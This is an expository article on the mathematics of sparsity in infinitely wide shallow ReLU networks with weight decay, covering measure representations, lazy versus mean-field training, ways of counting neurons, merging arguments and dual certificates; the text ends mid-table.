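# Why infinitely wide shallow ReLU networks end up using finitely many neurons

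## What do infinite width and feature learning mean for a shallow ReLU network?

A shallow ReLU network is a sum of m neurons, where m is the network's width. Each neuron maps an input x with d coordinates to a·max(0, w·x + b), where w and b are the input weights and bias and a is the output weight. The function max(0, z) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron is flat on one side of the boundary w·x + b = 0 and slopes on the other, and the place where the slope changes is called a kink. Deep networks stack many such layers, while a shallow network has only one, which makes it simple enough for exact theorems. Its output still depends nonlinearly on w and b, which is a central difficulty in deep networks too.

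People usually choose a width far larger than the data seem to need. Infinitely many settings of 1,000 neurons fit nine data points, and nothing in the network's formula favours the settings that use few neurons. But in an experiment in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026), a network of that size was trained on nine points with a mild penalty on large weights, and its neurons lined up along a handful of directions. A network with a handful of neurons therefore computes practically the same function. More width should not change this, because Liang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of directions in the infinite-width limit, and the bound depends only on the data points.

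To explain why this happens, we need a description of the network that still makes sense when the width m is infinite, and we need to know how training changes the neurons in that limit. There are two standard infinite-width limits, and in one of them the neurons barely move during training.

### Weight decay is a sum of absolute values in disguise

Let the data be n pairs (xⱼ, yⱼ), each an input and the number the network should output there. The network is

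f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ·max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

and training tries to make the following loss small:

L = (1/2n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + (λ/2m) Σᵢ (aᵢ² + |wᵢ|² + bᵢ²).

The first term measures the error on the data. The second is weight decay, with strength λ > 0. Gradient descent changes all the weights in small steps along the direction in which L falls fastest. Weight decay gets its name because it multiplies each weight by a factor slightly below one at every step. The data term then adds its correction.

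Weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights, but because of a symmetry of the ReLU, it is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of absolute values, which produces sparsity by setting some coefficients to zero. In ordinary linear regression, a penalty on squares shrinks all coefficients without setting any to zero.

Take any number c > 0, multiply w and b by c, and divide a by c. Since max(0, c·z) = c·max(0, z), the factors cancel and the neuron computes exactly the same function as before. Its weight decay cost does change. Write r = |(w, b)| for the length of the vector that contains the input weights and the bias. The cost of one neuron, up to the factor λ/m, satisfies

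½(a² + r²) = |a|·r + ½(|a| − r)².

Rescaling doesn't change the product |a|·r, because c cancels there too. Choosing c so that |a| and r become equal makes the last term zero, so the smallest penalty for computing the neuron's function is |a|·r. For example, a neuron with a = 8 and r = 2 has a penalty of ½(64 + 4) = 34. Rescaling it to a = 4 and r = 4 keeps the function the same and lowers the penalty to 16, which is 8 times 2.

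Gradient descent does this rescaling without a separate step. Wherever it could come to rest, the loss must have zero slope in c. The data term does not depend on c, and the penalty has zero slope in c only if a² = r². So every neuron that has settled is balanced, and the total penalty equals λ·(1/m) Σᵢ |aᵢ|·rᵢ, a sum of absolute values.

ICLR Blogposts' *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* works through a small example with two numbers p and q and the loss (pq − 1)² + (λ/2)(p² + q²). Minimizing over p and q with their product z = pq held fixed leaves (z − 1)² + λ|z|. Its minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2 when λ is below 2, and at exactly zero otherwise. If the penalty were λz², the minimum would be at 1/(1 + λ), which never reaches zero. A squared penalty on two factors can therefore make their product exactly zero, and it can switch off a neuron in the same way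 because a neuron is also a product of two factors.

The absolute-value form also does not change when a neuron is split into copies. If one neuron of total size 1 is split into k equal neurons with the same direction, the sum of absolute values is still 1. If the directions were instead fixed and only the squares of the output weights were penalised, the same split would lower the penalty from 1 to 1/k. The squared penalty therefore favours spreading the output weight over as many neurons as possible, and it corresponds to the lazy regime discussed below.

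### From a list of neurons to a measure on the sphere

A neuron's function depends only on the product a·r and the direction u = (w, b)/r, which is a vector of length one. If x̃ = (x, 1) is the input with a 1 appended, the neuron computes a·r·max(0, u·x̃). The possible directions u form the unit sphere in d + 1 dimensions, which is a circle when the inputs are numbers and an ordinary sphere when they are points in a plane.

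Now imagine a weight sitting on this sphere at the direction of each neuron, of size aᵢ·rᵢ/m and negative where aᵢ is negative. The mathematical name for such a distribution of positive and negative weight is a signed measure, μ, and a single point that carries weight is an atom. The network becomes an integral over the sphere:

f(x) = ∫ max(0, u·x̃) dμ(u).

For a network with m neurons, the integral is the old sum. The formula also allows measures without atoms, which spread their weight continuously and represent infinitely wide networks. These networks can compute functions that no finite network can. For example, when inputs lie on a line, a network can have evenly weighted neurons max(0, x − t) for every t between 0 and 1. Their integral over t is x²/2 for x between 0 and 1, a smooth curve, while a finite sum of neurons is always piecewise linear. An infinitely wide network could therefore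 keep its weight spread out, so training restricts the outcome when it ends in a few atoms.

The size of a measure μ is its total variation, ‖μ‖. For a set of atoms, it is the sum of the absolute values of their weights. In general, it is the largest value of ∫φ dμ over continuous functions φ on the sphere with values between −1 and 1. For atoms, the maximum occurs when φ equals +1 at each positive atom and −1 at each negative one.

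*On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks* (de Dios and Bruna, 2020) distinguishes two measures. The first is the distribution of the full triples (a, w, b), in which each neuron has mass 1/m. The second is the signed measure μ on the sphere, obtained by projecting each triple onto its direction with weight a·r. Two neurons with the same direction and opposite output weights cancel in μ, but both add to the weight decay. The weight decay of a network is therefore at least ‖μ‖, with equality when the neurons are balanced and none cancel. With enough neurons, minimising weight decay is equivalent to minimising ‖μ‖.

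Several measures can represent the same function. On the real line, f(x) = x equals max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which has a total variation of 2. It also equals max(0, x + 1) − max(0, −x − 1) − 1, where the constant comes from a neuron with w = 0, and this representation has a total variation of 2√2 + 1, or about 3.8. The variation norm of f is the smallest total variation among all its representations, which is 2 here. Only neurons with w > 0 contribute to the slope far to the right, and only those with w < 0 contribute far to the left. Each group must supply a slope of one, and since |w| ≤ 1, each needs a total variation of at least 1. Bach (2014) notes in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* that some measure always attains the smallest value, because the sphere is closed and bounded. Other authors call the variation norm the F1 norm or the Barron norm.

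The variation norm measures output weight, not the number of neurons. A function can have a small variation norm and still need infinitely many neurons, as x²/2 does on the unit interval. The theorems on sparsity therefore have to show that penalizing the variation norm controls the number of neurons.

### Why the problem is convex in the measure

In terms of the measure, training a network of unlimited width with weight decay means minimising

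(1/2n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + λ‖μ‖

over all signed measures on the sphere. Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, study the problem in this form, with a slightly different constant in front of the error. As λ shrinks to zero it approaches a second problem: among all measures whose network passes exactly through the data, find one with the smallest total variation. The function that such a measure represents is a minimum-norm interpolator.

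This problem is convex, meaning that the loss at any weighted average of two candidates is at most the same weighted average of their losses. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum. Both terms of the loss are convex in μ. The squared error is a convex function of the network's outputs, which are linear in μ, and the total variation is convex by the triangle inequality.

The loss is not convex in the weights. For example, (pq − 1)² is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but equals 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). Networks with several neurons have a second source of nonconvexity. Swapping two neurons leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights makes those neurons identical, which usually ruins the fit. Averaging the measures instead places the neurons of both networks side by side and halves their output, so two networks of width m average to a network of width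 up to 2m. Any finite limit on the width eventually blocks this operation, which is why the problem becomes convex at infinite width.

Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues (2005) showed in *Convex Neural Networks* that training becomes a convex problem with infinitely many variables when the number of hidden neurons is also learned, and they solved it by inserting one neuron at a time. Bach (journal version 2017) built a theory of prediction error on this approach, but noted that finding the next neuron to insert is computationally hard and left open whether any fast algorithm keeps the good guarantees. In April and May 2018, four groups independently turned from inserting neurons to gradient descent, the method used in practice. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) showed that a differential equation for the distribution of the neurons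 describes the training of a wide network. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2018) proved a law of large numbers of the same kind. *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) treated the neurons as interacting particles and found that the error from using only m neurons falls in proportion to 1/m. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) showed that if the training of an infinitely wide network starts from sufficiently varied neurons and converges, it converges to a global minimum.

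That last result needs its conditions because gradient descent does not move through the space of measures in straight lines. Mei and colleagues explain the obstacle by comparing the neurons to particles of a gas in the space of weights. Each training step moves every particle a little, and a particle cannot vanish in one region and reappear in another. If the gas starts in two separate clouds, the amount in each cloud therefore stays fixed for as long as the clouds remain apart. Convexity applies along the straight line between two measures, and following that line may require such a jump. We can therefore use convexity to work out what the best network looks like, but we need a further argument to show that training reaches it.

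### Two ways to make a network infinitely wide

The factor 1/m in front of the sum determines how far the neurons move during training, and most of what people mean by "infinite width" depends on this factor. It does not affect which functions the network can represent, since larger output weights can offset it.

The other common scaling factor is 1/√m. When the weights are initialized randomly with mean zero, the m neurons contribute terms of random sign, and their sum is typically of size √m. Dividing by √m keeps the initial output about the same size at every width, so it seems like the natural factor. Dividing by m instead makes the initial output shrink like 1/√m, so an infinitely wide network starts as the zero function.

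Suppose training has to change the output at some input by about one unit, and it changes the weights of each of the m neurons by an amount of order δ. Gradient descent coordinates these changes, so their effects on the output add up instead of cancelling. With the factor 1/√m, the output changes by about m·δ/√m = √m·δ, so δ = 1/√m is enough. In a network of a million neurons, each weight moves by about a thousandth. With the factor 1/m, the output changes by about m·δ/m = δ, so the weights have to move by about one unit whatever the width. That is enough for a neuron to turn to any direction, whereas with the factor 1/√m a neuron in a very wide network keeps almost the same direction it started with.

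Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, made this precise and gave the first case its name. They write the network with a general factor α(m) in front of the sum and define a quantity that compares how fast the network's derivatives change with how fast its loss falls. Where that quantity is small, the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights. For random initial weights at which the neurons cancel on average, it is at most of order

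1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)).

If α(m) = 1/√m, both terms go to zero and the network ends up in the lazy regime. The same happens whenever m·α(m) grows without bound. If α(m) = 1/m, the second term stays at one. This critical scaling leads to the mean-field limit of the four 2018 papers. The proof assumes smooth neurons, so it does not cover ReLU, but simulations with ReLU networks show the same difference between the two scalings.

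The linear approximation of a lazy network is a weighted sum of fixed functions that depend only on the random starting weights, and training adjusts only the coefficients. This is a kernel method, which predicts the value at a new point by combining the training labels according to a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. It is also close to the case mentioned earlier, where the directions stay fixed and the penalty is squared. Bach shows that such a penalty defines a smaller space of functions than the variation norm does, and that a single neuron in general does not belong to it. The method can't put an atom on one direction because it can only spread weight over the directions it started with. In the lazy limit, a network of a million neurons therefore keeps about a million directions in use, and its neurons do not line up.

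A network can also enter the lazy regime at a fixed width, if its output is scaled up. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three neurons, on inputs in the plane. The usual average over neurons is multiplied by an extra factor. With a factor of 0.1, the neurons grew and gathered around the directions of the three neurons they were imitating. With a factor of 30, they hardly moved, though the error fell in both runs. In a version with 100 input dimensions, Chizat and colleagues found that errors on new data got worse as the network became lazier. The finite network with a small factor resembles the mean-field limit, which suggests that theorems about infinite width are useful for understanding widths people use, at least in small problems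 like this one.

The first of those runs is an example of feature learning. Researchers disagree about the full definition, but Simon and colleagues give a minimum on which all agree: the values of the hidden neurons on a given input must change during training. For a shallow ReLU network, a stronger condition is that training changes the neurons' directions as well as their output weights. Liang and colleagues point out that a network can also learn a function with few straight pieces by keeping its input weights fixed and switching off most of its output weights, which they call feature selection. To establish feature learning, one therefore has to examine the weights as well as the learned function.

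### Activation patterns and cells

A neuron is active on a data point xⱼ if w·xⱼ + b > 0. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. The data points on which a neuron is active form its activation pattern, and all (w, b) with the same pattern form a cell. Directions vary continuously, but a finite set of data points divides them into finitely many cells.

The smallest useful example has two data points on a line, at x = −1 and x = 1. Each neuron is a point in a plane, with its input weight w on the horizontal axis and its bias b on the vertical axis. The neuron is active at x = 1 when w + b > 0, which is the region above the falling diagonal b = −w. It is active at x = −1 when b − w > 0, which is the region above the rising diagonal b = w. The two diagonals cross at the origin and divide the plane into four wedges, each of which is a cell.

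| Cell | Condition | max(0, w·x + b) at x = −1 | max(0, w·x + b) at x = 1 | Where the kink lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | b > \|w\| | b − w | b + w | outside the two points, or nowhere if w = 0 |
| Right | w > \|b\| | 0 | b + w | between them |
| Left | w < −\|b\| | b − w | 0 | between them |
| Bottom | b < −\|w\| | 0 | 0 | outside the two points, or nowhere if w = 0 |

Multiplying (w, b) by a positive number moves the point along a ray from the origin, so it stays in the same cell. Each cell therefore corresponds to a set of directions, and the four cells are quarter arcs on the circle of directions. In any dimension, each data point xⱼ defines a flat boundary through the origin of (w, b)-space, where w·xⱼ + b = 0, and these boundaries divide the space into cones. Liang and colleagues call these cones sectors, and Del Grande and colleagues call them dual regions.

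Within a single cell, a neuron's outputs at the data points are linear in (w, b). In the right-hand wedge, for example, the neuron outputs 0 at one data point and b + w at the other. The outputs bend only at the cell boundaries, where the neuron has its kink exactly at a data point. The error term of the loss depends on a neuron only through its outputs at the data points. So while a neuron stays inside its cell and all other weights stay fixed, the error term is a squared error as in linear regression, with (w, b) as the coefficients.

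There are also far fewer cells than the 2ⁿ possible lists of active points for n data points, because most of those lists belong to no neuron. On a line, a neuron is active on everything to one side of its kink, so n distinct points give only 2n patterns. The count also depends on the bias. In the worked example of ICLR Blogposts, which has no bias, a neuron on the line is max(0, w·x), and its kink is at zero. Only two of the four patterns for the points −1 and 1 are then possible, with the neuron active on the left point if w is negative and on the right one if w is positive.

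## How are the neurons that a very wide network uses counted?

The number of neurons in use depends on when two neurons are counted as one. Two neurons can lie in the same cell but point in different directions, or share a direction but have output weights of opposite sign. Papers differ on whether to count such pairs as one neuron or two, and their counts for the same network can differ by a factor of a hundred.

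### One network, several counts

Take a network of width 1,000 with one-dimensional inputs, and let the output weights already include the factor 1/m. Its neurons fall into four groups:

- 600 neurons with all weights at zero
- 250 copies of max(0, x − 1), each with output weight 1/250
- 100 copies of max(0, x), each with output weight 1/100
- 50 copies of max(0, −x), each with output weight −1/50

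The outputs of the copies add up, so the network computes max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The last two terms sum to x, so the function is f(x) = x + max(0, x − 1), whose slope rises from 1 to 2 at x = 1.

The simplest count is the number of non-zero neurons, which is 400. This count depends on how the weight is divided among copies of the same neuron. Replacing the 100 copies of max(0, x) with a single neuron of output weight 1 would reduce the count to 301 without changing the function.

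Counting distinct directions removes this dependence. The 400 neurons have only three directions, (1, −1)/√2, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the effective width is 3. De Dios and Bruna apply the same idea to the distribution of the triples (a, w, b). They call a distribution "effectively supported" on n points if n half-planes cover it. Each half-plane has a fixed (w, b) and contains the triples (a, βw, βb) for all a and all β ≥ 0. Half-planes are needed because rescaling a neuron changes its triple but not its function.

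The signed measure on the sphere has three atoms here, of weight √2, 1 and −1. The number of atoms can differ from the number of half-planes when neurons cancel. For example, if max(0, x + 5) replaces two of the zero neurons, once with output weight 1 and once with −1, the function and its three atoms stay the same, but covering the distribution now takes four half-planes. Cancelling neurons still add to the weight decay penalty, so no minimiser of the loss contains such a pair. The two counts therefore agree at a minimum, but they can differ during training.

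"Effective width" has other meanings too. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) uses it for the number of clusters of neurons, which is close to the meaning here. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) uses it for the number of features the network has learned, which grows with the amount of data.

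Kinks are a property of the function a network computes, not of its weights. Crossing the boundary of a neuron with input weight w and output weight a changes the slope by a·|w|. *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks* (Dereich and Kassing, 2021) adds up these changes over all neurons that share a boundary. Suppose 100 neurons with a boundary at x = 0 each change the slope by 1/100, and 50 others there each change it by −1/50. The changes sum to 0, so these 150 neurons produce no kink. If the only other boundary is at x = 1, where the changes sum to 1, the function has one kink and two linear regions. With two-dimensional inputs the kinks are lines, and three lines can divide the plane into seven regions.

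The last count is the smallest width that can represent the function. For this function it is 1, 2 or 3, depending on which terms the network has besides its neurons. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, add a linear term and a constant, so one neuron, max(0, x − 1), is enough. Dereich and Kassing add only a constant, and two neurons are then enough, because f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x) + 1. The network defined in the previous section has neither term, so it needs a third neuron, with w = 0, for the constant. Two neurons are not enough for that network. If both had their kink at x = 1, the output there would be zero, but f(1) = 1. If one of them were a constant, the output would be flat on one side of the kink, but f is not flat on either side.

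Dereich and Kassing prove that if a finite shallow network can represent a function with n kink boundaries, the smallest such network has n, n + 1 or n + 2 neurons, provided it can add any constant to its output. Each boundary needs at least one neuron, which can be active on either side. Switching the side changes the output only by a linear function, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. If some choice of sides matches the function up to a constant, n neurons are enough. Otherwise a linear function remains, and two more neurons, active on opposite sides of a shared boundary, can supply it. With one-dimensional inputs, one extra neuron is always enough because it can share an existing boundary.

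### The same function from different neurons

The least width therefore stays close to the number of kinks. The number of directions in a network can be far larger than either. Take inputs x = (x₁, x₂) in the plane and 1,000 neurons without bias, whose input weights have length one and point at the angles φ = 0.18°, 0.54°, 0.90° and so on around the circle. Give each the output weight cos φ/250. Every neuron has an opposite partner, and together the two compute a linear function,

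(cos φ/250)·(x₁ cos φ + x₂ sin φ).

Over the 500 pairs, the values of cos² φ add up to 250 and the products cos φ · sin φ sum to zero, so the network computes exactly x₁. Its neurons have 1,000 different directions, but the function has no kink, and two neurons could compute it.

| Count | Network for x + max(0, x − 1) | Ring of neurons for x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero neurons | 400 | 1,000 |
| Distinct directions | 3 | 1,000 |
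| Atoms | 3 | 1,000 |
| Kinks | 1 | 0 |
| Linear regions | 2 | 1 |
| Least width, with nothing free | 3 | 2 |

The ring's total variation is about 2.55, against 2 for the two neurons max(0, x₁) and −max(0, −x₁), so weight decay favours the smaller network by only about a fifth. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (Xia and Xu, 2025) gives exact conditions under which a shallow ReLU network can lose a neuron without changing its function. For example, this is always possible if three or more boundaries each carry a pair of opposite neurons. One neuron per boundary and a single linear function can replace the pairs, so a network with three such boundaries needs five neurons instead of six.

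A function can also look simple but have no finite shallow network that represents it. The function max(0, u, v) of two inputs u and v has only three linear regions. It is 0 where both inputs are negative, and elsewhere it equals the larger one. Its kinks lie along three half-lines that meet at the origin. A single neuron, however, has its kink along an entire line, and the slope changes by the same amount everywhere on that line. Neurons with kinks on other lines cannot cancel it except at the points where the lines cross. Dereich and Kassing show that the kinks of a finite shallow network therefore always form whole lines, so no such network can represent max(0, u, v).

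So a proof that training produces a function with few linear pieces does not bound the number of neurons, which gives Liang and colleagues a second reason to examine the weights directly. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that nearly every ReLU architecture has a region of weight settings in which the function determines the neurons up to their order and scale. For deep networks, they also construct a region where no neuron can be removed but the weights can still vary continuously without changing the function.

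The training data determine less about a network than its full function does. For any finite set of points in two or more dimensions, and any network size of at least two neurons, Xia and Xu construct two irreducible networks of that size that agree on all the points but differ elsewhere.

### Counting in a trained network

In a trained network, no two neurons have exactly the same direction and few weights are exactly zero, so counting directions requires tolerances. Liang and colleagues first drop every neuron whose vector (w, b) is shorter than 10⁻⁸. They then scale the remaining vectors to length one and group them by angle with DBSCAN, a standard clustering method that joins points with enough neighbours within a chosen distance.

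The number of neurons that pass the first tolerance depends on how long training lasts. A neuron that is inactive on every data point gets no gradient from the data, so only weight decay changes it. In the experiment, weight decay multiplies the neuron's weights by 1 − 2·10⁻⁵ at every step. Starting from a length of about 10⁻³, the neuron needs roughly 600,000 steps to fall below the tolerance. The run lasted two million steps, which is more than enough, but after 500,000 steps such neurons would still have been above the tolerance.

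The second tolerance matters more. Neighbours on the ring above are 0.36° apart. If three close points are enough for a cluster, DBSCAN with a distance of 0.4° links the entire ring into one cluster, although its neurons point in every direction. With 0.3°, it joins no neurons. The width of the clusters therefore matters, and in the experiment of Liang and colleagues none was wider than about 0.045°.

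The width of a cluster also limits the error from merging its neurons. *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) compresses networks by merging neurons with similar directions, which is exact for ReLU when the directions coincide. If two neurons with (w, b) of length one differ in direction by θ radians, their outputs differ by at most θ·|x̃|, where x̃ = (x, 1). At 0.045°, the error per unit of output weight is less than a thousandth of |x̃|. A tolerance of 5° would allow an error of almost a tenth of |x̃|.

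### Graded counts

Some recent work replaces the cut-off for small neurons with a graded measure. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, use the participation ratio, which in terms of output weights gives an effective neuron count of

(Σᵢ |aᵢ|)² / Σᵢ aᵢ².

If k neurons have equal output weights and the others have output weights of zero, the effective count is k. In one experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons were trained on addition modulo 31. Each neuron in these networks has several outgoing weights, so the length of its vector of outgoing weights was used in place of |a|. The first hidden layer had an effective count of about 154, and about 84 of its neurons had outgoing weights below a tenth of the layer's average.

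For the width-1,000 network above, the formula gives 9/0.034, or about 265, which is between the number of directions (three) and the number of non-zero neurons (400). The participation ratio measures how evenly the weight is spread over the neurons, and it counts copies as different neurons. Splitting every neuron into two equal halves would therefore double the ratio to about 529 without changing the function.

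The effective count depends on the network's width and on the training method. Sager and colleagues found an effective count of 154 at width 256 and 332 at width 2,048. When they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the layer received one of the same length, the count at width 256 rose to 254. The networks still solved the task with the same method, based on periodic functions, and test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

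Rescaling a neuron also changes the formula's result, because it changes a even though the function stays the same. Weight decay with plain gradient descent fixes the scale by balancing the neurons, but other training methods may not. Sager and colleagues therefore also multiplied each neuron's outgoing weight by its average activation, which cancels the rescaling. This lowered the participation ratio of the ordinary network from 0.60 to 0.34, or from 154 neurons to about 87. A third version, based on how much the output changes when one neuron is removed, gave 0.42, or about 108 neurons.

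A graded count of different neurons has to merge the copies first. The formula gives 2.9 for the three atoms of the width-1,000 network, slightly below 3 because the atoms differ in size. For networks whose neurons each respond to a single frequency, *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) similarly adds up the power at each frequency over all neurons, then compares the number of frequencies present with the participation ratio of these totals.

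*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies the same formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance of the hidden activations, which gives the number of linear dimensions that the activations occupy. This can be far below the number of directions. For example, ten neurons max(0, x + t) with different t > 0 have ten directions. If their kinks all lie to the left of the data, each neuron outputs x + t on the data, so their activations vary along only one dimension.

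### Sparse activations are something else

"Sparse" often refers to activations, meaning that only a small share of the neurons is active on any one input. In the width-1,000 network, this share is 35% at x = 2, where the copies of max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x) are active, 10% at x = 0.5, and 5% at x = −1. The effective width is 3 regardless of the input.

A small share of active neurons does not imply a small effective width. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons max(0, x − t), with t spread evenly between 0 and 1. At x = 0.01 only about ten are active, or 1%, yet the network has 1,000 different directions and as many kinks. A large share of active neurons does not imply a large effective width either, since 1,000 copies of max(0, x) are all active on every positive input but act as one neuron. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) accordingly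 reports the concentration of activity, the share of dead neurons and the redundancy among neurons as separate quantities. Work on pruning uses "sparse network" in another sense. In *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?* (Le, Riccietti and Gribonval, 2023), for example, individual weights are held at zero, and a neuron with a few remaining connections still counts as a full neuron.

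## Why does weight decay leave at most one neuron for each activation pattern?

If two neurons are active on the same data points, a single neuron can usually replace them with a smaller weight decay penalty and without changing any prediction on the data. A network that keeps both is then not optimal. A finite dataset has only finitely many activation patterns, so an optimal network has finitely many distinct neurons, however wide it is. De Dios and Bruna proved this by merging neurons. Del Grande and colleagues gave a different proof, which also shows the direction each neuron must have and when the optimal network is unique.

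### Merging two neurons

Take two data points, x = 1 and x = 2, and two neurons with output weight 1, one with (w, b) = (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). The first computes max(0, x) and the second computes the constant 1, so together they output 2 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2. Adding their (w, b) vectors and keeping the output weight at 1 gives a single neuron that computes max(0, x + 1), which has the same outputs at both points. The penalty on a neuron with output weight 1 is the length of (w, b), so merging the two reduces the total penalty from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

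The merge changes the function away from the data points. At x = −2, the two neurons output 0 + 1 = 1, while the merged neuron outputs max(0, −1) = 0. If x = −2 were a third data point, the merge would change a prediction and could make the fit worse. Neuron (1, 0) is inactive at x = −2 and neuron (0, 1) is active, so the third data point would put them in different cells.

Two neurons in the same cell can always be merged if their output weights have the same sign. Let v₁ and v₂ be their vectors |a|·(w, b). Cells are convex cones, so v₁ + v₂ lies in the same cell. Within a cell, a neuron's outputs on the data are linear in its vector, so one neuron with the vector v₁ + v₂ and the same output sign matches the combined outputs of the pair. By the triangle inequality, |v₁ + v₂| is less than |v₁| + |v₂| unless the two vectors point in the same direction.

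When the weight is spread continuously over a cell, the same step replaces it with a single neuron whose vector is the sum of all the small vectors. For example, the evenly weighted neurons max(0, x − t) with t between 0 and 1, which made up x²/2 earlier, all belong to one cell if no data point lies strictly between 0 and 1. The single neuron max(0, x − ½) then gives the same outputs on the data as all of them combined, and the weight decay penalty falls from about 1.148 to 1.118.

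Two neurons of opposite sign need a different step, because the difference of their vectors can lie outside the cell. The positive neuron has the vector s·u₁ and the negative one t·u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are different directions in the cell. Subtracting a small vector ε·u₂ from both leaves the outputs on the data unchanged as long as s·u₁ − ε·u₂ is still in the cell, which is true for small ε if u₁ is not on the cell's boundary. The negative neuron's vector becomes shorter by ε and the positive neuron's vector grows by less than ε, so the total penalty falls.

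De Dios and Bruna conclude that every minimum-norm interpolator has finitely many directions, and that their number is at most of order n to a power proportional to d. The result also holds for the penalized problem with any penalty strength λ > 0. The choice of loss does not matter, because merging leaves all predictions on the data unchanged.

They also show that all optimal networks with a neuron in a given cell use the same direction there. Suppose two optimal networks had neurons in the same cell with different directions. Because the problem is convex in the measure, the average of the two networks would also be optimal. But the average would have two different neurons in one cell, and merging them would lower the objective, which contradicts the average being optimal. Optimal networks can therefore differ only in how they distribute output weight over a fixed list of directions, with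 at most one per cell.

These theorems are about exact minimisers. The gain from merging two neurons shrinks with the square of the angle between them. For two equal neurons 1° apart, merging reduces their weight decay penalty by less than 0.004%. A network can therefore be very close to the minimum and still have neurons pointing in many slightly different directions, so the theorems do not determine how closely a trained network's neurons will line up.

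### Kinks that pass through data points

De Dios and Bruna's claim that each cell contains at most one neuron is not quite right. They define cells to include their boundaries, so neighbouring cells overlap. Their proof moves weight between neurons of opposite sign, and this can fail if both neurons are on the cell's boundary.

Consider four data points on a line, with label 1 at x = 1 and label 0 at x = −1, 0 and 2. The function

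f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1)

passes through all of them, and the next subsection shows that it is the only minimum-norm interpolator. Its neurons have their kinks at x = 0 and x = 1, which are both data points. The closed cell of neurons that are active to their right and have a kink anywhere from 0 to 1 contains both.

The two neurons cannot merge. Their combined vector is (1, 0) − 2·(1, −1) = (−1, 2). A neuron with this vector gives the correct values, 1 and 0, at x = 1 and x = 2, but it is also active at x = −1 and x = 0, where it outputs 3 and 2 instead of 0.

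The theorem holds if activation patterns record, for each data point, whether the neuron is active there, inactive there, or has its kink exactly there. The two neurons in the example then have different patterns, since one has its kink at x = 0 and the other at x = 1. When neurons share such a three-valued pattern, moving a small ε·u₂ never changes the pattern, so at most one direction per pattern remains. There are finitely many three-valued patterns, so optimal networks still have finitely many neurons. The argument that all optimal networks share their directions also holds, with one direction per three-valued pattern.

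### A certificate of optimality

The merging argument shows that some networks are not optimal. To prove that a particular network is optimal, Del Grande and colleagues use a dual certificate, a function η on the sphere of directions. The method comes from super-resolution, which recovers the positions of point sources from coarse measurements.

The certificate follows from asking how the loss responds to a tiny new neuron. Suppose the measure μ minimises the loss and f is its network. Add a neuron of weight ε > 0 in direction u. To first order, the error term changes by

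−ε·(1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))·max(0, u·x̃ⱼ),

where x̃ⱼ = (xⱼ, 1), and the penalty rises by at most λ·ε. The total cannot fall, because μ is a minimiser. Dividing by λ·ε gives η(u) ≤ 1, where

η(u) = Σⱼ pⱼ·max(0, u·x̃ⱼ) with pⱼ = (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))/(nλ).

Adding a neuron with negative weight gives η(u) ≥ −1 in the same way. If μ already has a positive atom at u, removing a little of its weight cannot lower the loss either, so η(u) = 1. Similarly, η(u) = −1 at a negative atom. Therefore η lies between −1 and 1 everywhere and equals 1 or −1 wherever the optimal network has a neuron.

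As λ goes to zero, the errors yⱼ − f(xⱼ) go to zero too, but their ratios pⱼ to nλ converge. The limit gives a certificate for the minimum-norm interpolation problem. For this problem, a short calculation shows that a certificate proves optimality. Let μ fit the data and satisfy the conditions above for some numbers pⱼ, and let ν be any other measure that fits the data. Then

‖ν‖ ≥ ∫η dν = Σⱼ pⱼ·yⱼ = ∫η dμ = ‖μ‖.

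The inequality holds because |η| ≤ 1. The middle steps hold because integrating η against a measure gives the sum of pⱼ times the network's output at xⱼ, and both networks output yⱼ there. So no network that fits the data has a smaller total variation than μ. If ν has the same total variation, the inequality is an equality, so ν has weight only where |η| = 1, with the same sign as η. The same certificate η therefore restricts the neurons of every optimal network.

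For the four data points above, at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2, we take p = (1, −2 − √2, 1 + 2√2, −√2), or about (1, −3.41, 3.83, −1.41). The table gives η for a neuron with (w, b) of length one that is active to the right of its kink.

| Position of the kink | Active data points | η(w, b) | Values as the kink moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left of −1 | all four | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 0, 1, 2 | w − b | from 0 up to 1 |
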